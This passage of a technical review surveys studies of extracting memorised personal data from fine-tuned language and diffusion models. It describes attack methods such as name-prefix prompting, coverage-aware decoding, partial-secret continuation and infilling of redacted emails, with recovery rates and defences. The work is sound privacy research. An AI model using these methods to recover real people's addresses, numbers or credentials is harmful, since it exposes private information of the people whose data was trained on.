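Differential privacy changes the training process rather than the text. At each training step, the software limits how far any single record can move the model's parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change. This guarantees that, for any set of possible training results, the probability of a result in that set when a given record is in the data is at most *e*^ε times the probability when it is not, plus a small constant. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

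The table shows the results for the 774-million-parameter model fine-tuned on the judgments. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

| | No defence | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Names inferred from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
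| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

With ε = 8, the bound alone would allow one record to make an outcome about 2,981 (*e*^ε) times more likely. The measured protection was much better. But the bound covers one record at a time, and the average name in the judgments occurred more than four times. Names that occurred only once sometimes leaked from the undefended models but never from those trained with differential privacy.

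The zeros for scrubbing are less conclusive than they look, because Lukas and colleagues used automatic taggers both to remove names and to decide which strings counted as names. A name the taggers missed would stay in the training text but never become a target. The paper cites a modern tagger that found 97 per cent of names in clinical data but only 80 per cent of care unit numbers.

### Private details in chatbot conversations

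Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, built two datasets to imitate the conversations a company might use to fine-tune a chatbot. They took medical and legal questions and their replies from Reddit, and assigned each question to an invented person. A language model then wrote further turns in which that person asked for help with tasks such as writing an email to a doctor.

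The assistant's replies contained the invented email address, city or date of birth. This kind of fine-tuning computes the loss only on the replies, so the model was trained to produce these details. Each person appeared in an average of about 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations. The email addresses usually combined some form of the person's name with extra letters and digits, so they were harder to guess than a typical office address.

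The main target was Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The attacker always knew the person's name and wrote a prefix such as "The date of birth of Marta Ellingsby is". At five of the six levels of knowledge, he had something to add:

- A redacted record is the assistant's actual reply up to the missing detail, with other private details removed. It is close to a true prefix.
- A sample of the format imitates the dataset's style but contains made-up content, such as a headache or a wage dispute. It reveals nothing about the target.
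- A summary describes the person's symptoms or legal problem in at most two sentences.
- Keywords describe the same problem in fewer than ten words.
- Demographics are facts such as age, gender, race or profession.

The attack returned 50 candidates for each detail. The table shows how often the right one was among them.

| Known besides the name | Email address, medical | Email address, legal | City, medical | Date of birth, medical |
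|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | 20.8% | 13.6% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
| Format of the dataset | 21.1% | 20.3% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Summary | 20.7% | 11.7% | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| Keywords | 21.0% | 12.4% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| Demographics | 21.1% | 19.1% | 20.9% | 1.5% |
| Nothing | 15.9% | 14.9% | 15.7% | 0.2% |

For email addresses, knowing what the records looked like helped at least as much as having the target's own redacted record. Likewise, in the Enron tests, a name-only prompt worked better with an imitation email header or text from another person's message added. In the legal data, a summary or keywords gave lower recovery rates than the name alone. Furukawa and Oprea conclude that partial knowledge can improve recovery, which holds for most of the medical results but not for facts about a person's legal case.

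It is unclear whether the redacted legal record helps the attacker. The 13.6 per cent is an average over people, but the paper's comparison of decoding methods gives 20.1 per cent for the same attack, perhaps because it counts every record separately. The name alone gives 14.9 per cent in both calculations, so the redacted record appears to help only in the second.

Some of these successes were guesses. Before fine-tuning, the model's 50 candidates already included the right email address for 7.9 per cent of the people in the medical data, given only their names. Fine-tuning doubled that rate. With redacted records, fine-tuning raised it from 9.0 to 20.8 per cent. For cities, the gain from fine-tuning was 14.6 percentage points with a redacted record and 4.7 with a name alone. Furukawa and Oprea left out New York and Los Angeles because the original model suggested them for almost everyone.

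The model leaked hardly any dates of birth. An attacker who knew a person's exact age and when it was recorded could narrow the date of birth to about 365 possibilities. Fifty different guesses would then succeed about 14 per cent of the time, far more often than the model did.

Larger models leaked more email addresses. When the attacker had a summary, fine-tuning raised the share of medical addresses found among the first five candidates by 4.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points for the 14-billion one, but not for the 3-billion one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that the researchers fine-tuned through Google's interface, also leaked addresses. When the attacker had only a name, the share found among 50 candidates rose from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent.

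Furukawa and Oprea also scrubbed the data with an automatic tool. It found every email address but missed 38 per cent of the locations, and it marked many medication quantities and postcodes as dates. They report no attack on the models trained on scrubbed text, so the remaining risk is unknown. Scrubbing the text also made the output of the model trained on it less useful. In 36 per cent of the medical turns that required personal details, the model wrote a placeholder instead of a name or date.

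### Finding an identifier by its score

Furukawa and Oprea searched for these candidates with a method they call coverage-aware decoding (COVA). Beam search may discard the start of the right answer too early. In their example, "12/1" may look more likely than "12/3" even though "12/31" is the most likely complete date.

COVA extends every partial answer and starts to discard them only when there are at least 500. It keeps a list of finished answers that have the right format, ranked by total probability. Adding a token can never raise an answer's total probability, so the search can stop once no partial answer is more probable than the least probable answer on the list.

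For cities and dates, COVA then reorders the top candidates, because a common city may be likely after any prompt, whoever the prompt is about. It takes each candidate's log probability after the target's prefix and subtracts its log probability after a generic prefix, such as "The date of birth is".

Suppose a model gives Chicago a 5 per cent chance after both a prefix with Marta Ellingsby's name and a generic one. It gives Dunmere, an invented small town, a 0.05 per cent chance after her name and 0.001 per cent after the generic prefix. Greedy decoding will never produce Dunmere, and a hundred random draws have about a 5 per cent chance of producing it. But her name makes Dunmere fifty times as likely and leaves Chicago's probability unchanged, so ranking places by the ratio of the two probabilities moves Dunmere to the top.

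Scoring can find such an answer even when it is too unlikely to appear in decoded text, because scoring requires only a difference between candidates. An attacker with a list of towns could score Dunmere even if top-k sampling excluded it. COVA builds its own list, however, so it still misses any answer its search doesn't find. The comparison can also favor a candidate that is only a good guess, for instance if a surname is common in one region.

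When the prefix contained only a name, COVA's 50 candidates included 15.9 per cent of the medical email addresses, compared with 10.1 per cent for beam search and 4.0 per cent for top-k sampling. When the prefix was a redacted record, COVA's lead over beam search was smaller, at 19.9 per cent against 17.8 per cent. A wider search thus helped most when the prefix gave less information. The new ranking cannot explain these gains, because it was not applied to email addresses.

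All of this requires token probabilities. Google's interface gave them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so Furukawa and Oprea had to limit the search on Gemini and omit the second calculation.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Wei and colleagues made the same comparison with invented biographies they had inserted into the pretraining data. They tested four levels of attacker knowledge, in which the attacker knew the text on both sides of a missing detail, all the text before it, only the person's name and nationality, or only the name. The attacker either chose among 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) or had the model write the answer.

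Choosing the correct detail from a set of options was easier than generating it. Accuracy fell considerably when the attacker knew only the person's name. Shorter prompts also made most details late in the biography harder to recover, probably because these prompts left out more of the text that had preceded those details in training.

Email addresses were an exception, and the model could write them with high accuracy at every level of knowledge tested. Even when all the candidates looked alike, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens chose the right address 86 per cent of the time for heavily repeated biographies. The model could also write a random ID number after the full preceding text and pick it from a list, but it produced a generic sentence when prompted with only the name, so a test using only that prompt would have missed a memorized identifier.

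Wei and colleagues also trained a model on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. Given the text on both sides of a missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter version chose the correct one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the model trained on exact copies. But when the attacker knew only the name, the model trained on reworded versions revealed more details. A person may therefore be easier to target by name if their details appear in many differently worded documents than if they appear in many copies of one document.

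### Three quarters of the secret

For *Surprise Masking*, researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter open model on code containing a total of 100 invented usernames, folder paths, account IDs and recovery credentials. Each value appeared in 100 training conversations. The attacker received about the first three quarters of each value's tokens, but none of the surrounding text, and drew up to 128 continuations at temperature 1.

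The defence uses a public reference model to find text that is hard to predict, such as random credentials. Training then leaves those tokens out of the loss, so they remain as context but the model does not directly learn to produce them.

The table shows the share of values recovered at least once, including near matches. In a near match, the number of edits needed to correct the hidden part is at most 35 per cent of its length in tokens.

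| Private tokens left out of the loss | 1 draw | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 49.3% | 53.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| 59% | 22.3% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 32.7% |
| 79% | 15.3% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| 95% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Requiring an exact match lowers the undefended rate after 128 draws from 66.3 to 54.3 per cent. It lowers the rate at the strongest setting to zero.

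Without the defence, eight draws recovered 49.3 per cent of the values, far below the about 90 per cent expected if all values had been equally easy to extract. Recovery after 128 draws ranged from 9 per cent for usernames to 95 per cent for folder paths.

Guessing explains almost none of this, because 128 draws recovered nothing when the researchers left exactly the private values out of the training loss. The strongest defence did not visibly reduce coding ability. However, it works by finding unpredictable text, and an email address built from its owner's name may be too predictable for it to catch. In a separate test on text with many kinds of personal information, unpredictability separated private strings from ordinary text much less well than it did in this code.

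A true prefix, the text before an identifier in its record, indicates which record the model should continue, but the model must still produce the whole identifier. Revealing part of the identifier instead provides none of that context but leaves far less to recover. For example, the first three quarters of mellingsby@northquay.example is "mellingsby@northquay.", and anyone could guess the rest. If an attacker knows seven digits of a ten-digit phone number, only 1,000 possibilities remain, and 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12 per cent of the time. The random credentials in this experiment were much harder to guess, so its recovery rates are evidence of memorization, but they are not comparable with those for true prefixes.

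The known part must also come first, because the model generates text from left to right. A receipt showing the last four digits of a card number is therefore of little use for this attack. The attacker could put possible beginnings in front of those digits and score each complete number, as Lukas and colleagues did with names, but there are far too many beginnings to try.

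## Diffusion language models: text before and after the identifier

The models described so far generate text from left to right, so an attacker who also knows the words after an identifier can't directly use them to fill the gap. Lukas and colleagues addressed this by sampling candidates and scoring each one in the gap. A diffusion language model can use the text on both sides directly because it fills in missing tokens at any position.

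### How a diffusion model fills a gap

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each text with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the original tokens from those that remain. The loss covers only the masked tokens.

To write a reply, LLaDA starts with a row of masks after the prompt. At each step, it predicts a token for every mask at once, keeps some of the predictions and masks the others again. In one common setting, it keeps the predictions with the highest probability. It then uses the kept tokens to predict the rest, and repeats this until no masks are left. The user chooses the number of steps. The model writes one token at a time, not necessarily from left to right, if there are as many steps as tokens, and several at once if there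 are fewer.

The main advantage of these models is speed. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. The model starts from random tokens instead of masks, but it also refines the whole block at every pass.

Tokens chosen in the same step can clash, because the model picks each one independently. Suppose the model must fill in the two tokens before the @ sign in Marta Ellingsby's address, with the same probabilities as before. The first token is "marta" with a probability of 0.44 and "m" with 0.33, and "ellingsby" follows "m" with a probability of 0.90. Suppose also that "ellingsby" follows no other first token and is the most likely second token overall. Its overall probability is then 0.33 × 0.90, or about 0.30. A model that always takes the most likely token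 can then produce three different results.

| Order of filling | Result |
|---|---|
| Both tokens at once | martaellingsby |
| First token, then second | marta.ellingsby |
| Second token, then first | mellingsby |

Only the last order gives the true address, because "m" is the only opening that fits once "ellingsby" is in place. A model that starts with its most confident prediction would fill in "marta" first and get the address wrong.

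### Five placements of the known text

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested how much the position of the known text matters. They took passages of 100 tokens, revealed some of the tokens and masked the rest. They compared five placements:

- In the prefix placement, the attacker knows the beginning of the passage.
- In the suffix placement, he knows the end.
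- In the edge placement, he knows equal amounts of the beginning and the end.
- In the middle placement, he knows an unbroken stretch from the middle.
- In the random placement, he knows tokens scattered through the passage.

Wang and Asokan tested LLaDA and Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters. The models' developers have not published the pretraining data, so Wang and Asokan fine-tuned both models for five passes over 10,000 texts from the Pile. They then tested them on 5,000 passages from those texts with greedy decoding, one token per step. A passage counted as extracted only if every hidden token was correct. The table shows the results for LLaDA.

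| Known tokens, out of 100 | Edge | Random | Prefix | Suffix | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 40 | 0.28% | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.41% | 0.37% | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.12% |
| 60 | 0.65% | 0.58% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| 70 | 0.90% | 0.87% | 0.38% | 0.42% | 0.27% |

These rates are very low, even though the model had just been trained on the texts five times. With 50 known tokens, it reproduced about 9 of the 5,000 passages with the prefix placement and about 20 with the edge placement. With 30 known tokens, the two placements differed by only one or two passages. Dream reproduced even fewer passages, but it too reproduced more with the edge placement (0.14 per cent) than with the prefix placement (0.04 per cent).

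The increase down each column is not comparable with the prefix curves for GPT-J. Carlini and colleagues kept the target at 50 tokens, but here it shrinks from 70 tokens to 30 as the known text grows, so some of the increase would occur even if the extra context had no effect.

With 50 known tokens, LLaDA got about 8 per cent of the hidden tokens right in both the edge and the middle placement, but it completed more than three times as many passages with the edge placement. Distance from the known text doesn't explain the difference, because no hidden token is more than 25 positions from a known one in either placement. One possible reason is that the middle placement leaves two stretches to fill, each with known text at only one end.

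When the hidden tokens were placed at random, LLaDA got 56 per cent of them right but completed only 0.37 per cent of the passages. A count of correct tokens can therefore be misleading, because grammar and the neighbouring words are often enough to guess a single missing token.

Infilling can also recover a prompt from its reply. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA on 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies. It then reproduced 10.3 per cent of the replies from their prompts and 3.4 per cent of the prompts from their replies. They describe this as a risk to people who type private questions into a deployed model. But they tested only conversations in the training data, so the risk applies to users whose chats a company later trains on.

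Being able to mask any part of a text also helps with membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mask many subsets of a text's tokens and combine the results to judge whether the model was trained on the text.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

To test identifier extraction, Wang and Asokan fine-tuned the models on 10,000 Enron emails. They again revealed 50 of 100 tokens, but chose passages with at least one identifier in the hidden half. Each placement had its own set of 2,000 passages for email addresses and 450 for phone numbers. They define recall as the share of distinct hidden identifiers that appear anywhere in the model's outputs, so an address counts even if the model wrote it in the wrong passage.

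| LLaDA | Prefix | Suffix | Edge | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, training emails | 1.95% | 2.20% | 6.33% | 2.71% |
| Email addresses, unseen emails | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Phone numbers, training emails | 1.75% | 1.43% | 4.56% | 4.56% |
| Phone numbers, unseen emails | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.16% |

The model recovered about three times as many email addresses when given the text on both sides of them as when given only the prefix. Guessing explains little of this result, because recall was far lower for Enron emails the model had not seen in fine-tuning, and LLaDA recovered almost none of the addresses in the training emails before fine-tuning. The results for phone numbers are less certain, because they varied a good deal between the five copies of the model that Wang and Asokan trained.

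Text on both sides increased the number of correct addresses but did not make each address more likely to be correct. About 28 per cent of the addresses that LLaDA wrote with the edge placement were correct, compared with 34 per cent with the prefix. This difference is well within the variation between copies.

The prefix in this test is also weaker than most of the true prefixes in earlier experiments, which ended just before the identifier. Here the address can begin anywhere in the hidden half, and the model must also fill in any text before it. When Wang and Asokan extended the known text to the token just before the address, LLaDA's recall rose to 16.3 per cent. Recall therefore depended more on where the prefix ended than on whether the attacker also knew some of the later text.

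### Filling in a redacted email

The fairest test of what the later text adds is to hide only the identifier and show the model everything around it. Wang and Asokan call this targeted infilling. Their attacker has a redacted copy of the training emails, perhaps because a court ordered a company to release them with personal information blacked out. The attacker puts masks where the identifiers were and has the model fill them in.

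They compared the two diffusion models with Llama 2, a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters, after similar fine-tuning on the Enron emails. They also tried the method from Lukas and colleagues, sampling 16 candidates for each address. The table shows the share of email addresses recovered.

| Attack | LLaDA | Dream | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address, one greedy attempt | 16.3% | 2.9% | 35.9% |
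| Sixteen samples, ranked with the text after the address | 23.4% | 4.7% | 49.9% |
| Targeted infilling | 40.5% | 10.8% | not applicable |

A prefix test can substantially understate leakage when the attacker also knows the text that follows the identifier. When given only the prefix, LLaDA leaks less than half as many addresses as Llama 2. But an attacker with the redacted emails could recover 40.5 per cent of the addresses from LLaDA, more than a greedy prefix attack recovers from Llama 2.

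This applies to left-to-right models too. Llama 2's rate rose by 14 percentage points when the attacker sampled candidates and used the later text to choose one, although some of that gain may come from making 16 attempts instead of one. With this method, Llama 2 still leaked more than LLaDA did under targeted infilling.

Some of the 40.5 per cent may be guesses, because many Enron addresses follow a standard pattern. Wang and Asokan argue that the recovered addresses must be memorized because LLaDA recovered only 1.4 per cent of them before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also teaches the model Enron's naming pattern, which would help it guess addresses it had never seen. A test on unseen emails would separate memorization from guessing, but they report one only for the other placements, where the model has to fill 50 tokens and guessing an address is much harder. The results for phone numbers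 are better evidence of memorization because phone numbers are harder to guess. Targeted infilling recovered 28.9 per cent of them from LLaDA and 35.8 per cent from Dream, compared with less than 1 per cent from either model before fine-tuning.

The test also makes the attack easier by using one mask for each hidden token, which reveals the identifier's exact length in tokens. A black bar on a page shows only roughly how long the identifier is, so an attacker would have to try several numbers of masks.

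These rates come from models fine-tuned for five passes on a small set of emails, so they don't indicate how much LLaDA or Dream would leak from their original training data. Further training can also change the rates. After Wang and Asokan trained the Enron version of LLaDA on general prompts and replies, it recovered fewer email addresses with every placement, but its recall of phone numbers hardly fell.

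### The number and order of steps

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, under certain conditions, using more sampling steps never lowers the chance of reproducing a training text exactly. The example above shows why. If the model samples both tokens of Marta Ellingsby's address in one step, it picks "m" with a probability of 0.33 and "ellingsby" with a probability of about 0.30, so it gets both with a probability of about 0.10. If it samples "m" first and uses it to predict the second token, the probability is 0.33 × 0.90, or about 0.30.

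The proof assumes that extra correct context never makes a remaining token less likely. This is usually true, but Tiwari and Suh found exceptions when they lengthened the prefixes of names. The proof also assumes that the model fills the tokens in the same order however many steps it takes.

To test the prediction, Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters. They chose 200 partly masked passages that the model had a fair chance of completing in one step, and generated completions for each 10,000 times with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps and with one step per token. The typical success rate rose with the number of steps.

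They then fine-tuned the smaller diffusion model, LLaDA and a left-to-right model for one pass over the Enron emails. The left-to-right model matched the smaller diffusion model in size, pretraining data and number of pretraining tokens. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. Using the measure from Hayes and colleagues, they counted an identifier as extractable if it had at least a 50 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 draws.

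| Model | Steps | Email addresses, of 3,000 | Phone numbers, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | one | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | one per token | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | one | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | one per token | 179 | 23 |
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion | | 213 | 5 |

LLaDA exposed about 20 times as many email addresses with one step per token as with a single step. Even so, 179 addresses are only 6 per cent of the total, and the standard is generous, since an address counts as exposed if each draw has at least about a one-in-14,000 chance of producing it.

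Wang and Asokan also found that more steps increased recall. LLaDA recovered considerably more addresses when it kept its most confident predictions at each step than when it kept a random selection. It recovered fewer addresses when they made it fill the text in small blocks from left to right. Raising the temperature had little effect as long as it stayed below 1.

The result for small blocks seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' suggestion that exact reproduction is most likely in the limiting case of left-to-right writing, but their proof compares different numbers of steps in a single order. It gives no reason to expect left-to-right to be the best order, and in the three-way example above, the true address came from filling the second token first.

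A model that writes many tokens per pass to save time will probably leak less than these tests suggest. That is little protection if the model's weights are public, because an attacker can choose a slower setting. Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time from left to right, so an ordinary prefix attack is possible too.

Given only the text before each address, the left-to-right model exposed 213 addresses and the diffusion model of the same size exposed 16. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder for a model to learn long unbroken sequences. The diffusion model may also have learned less from its training overall. Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that diffusion models need 16 times as much computation as left-to-right models to predict text equally well, though they doubt the two can be compared so directly. LLaDA came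 close to the left-to-right model's count for email addresses, but it is seven times as large and was trained on about 150 times as many tokens.
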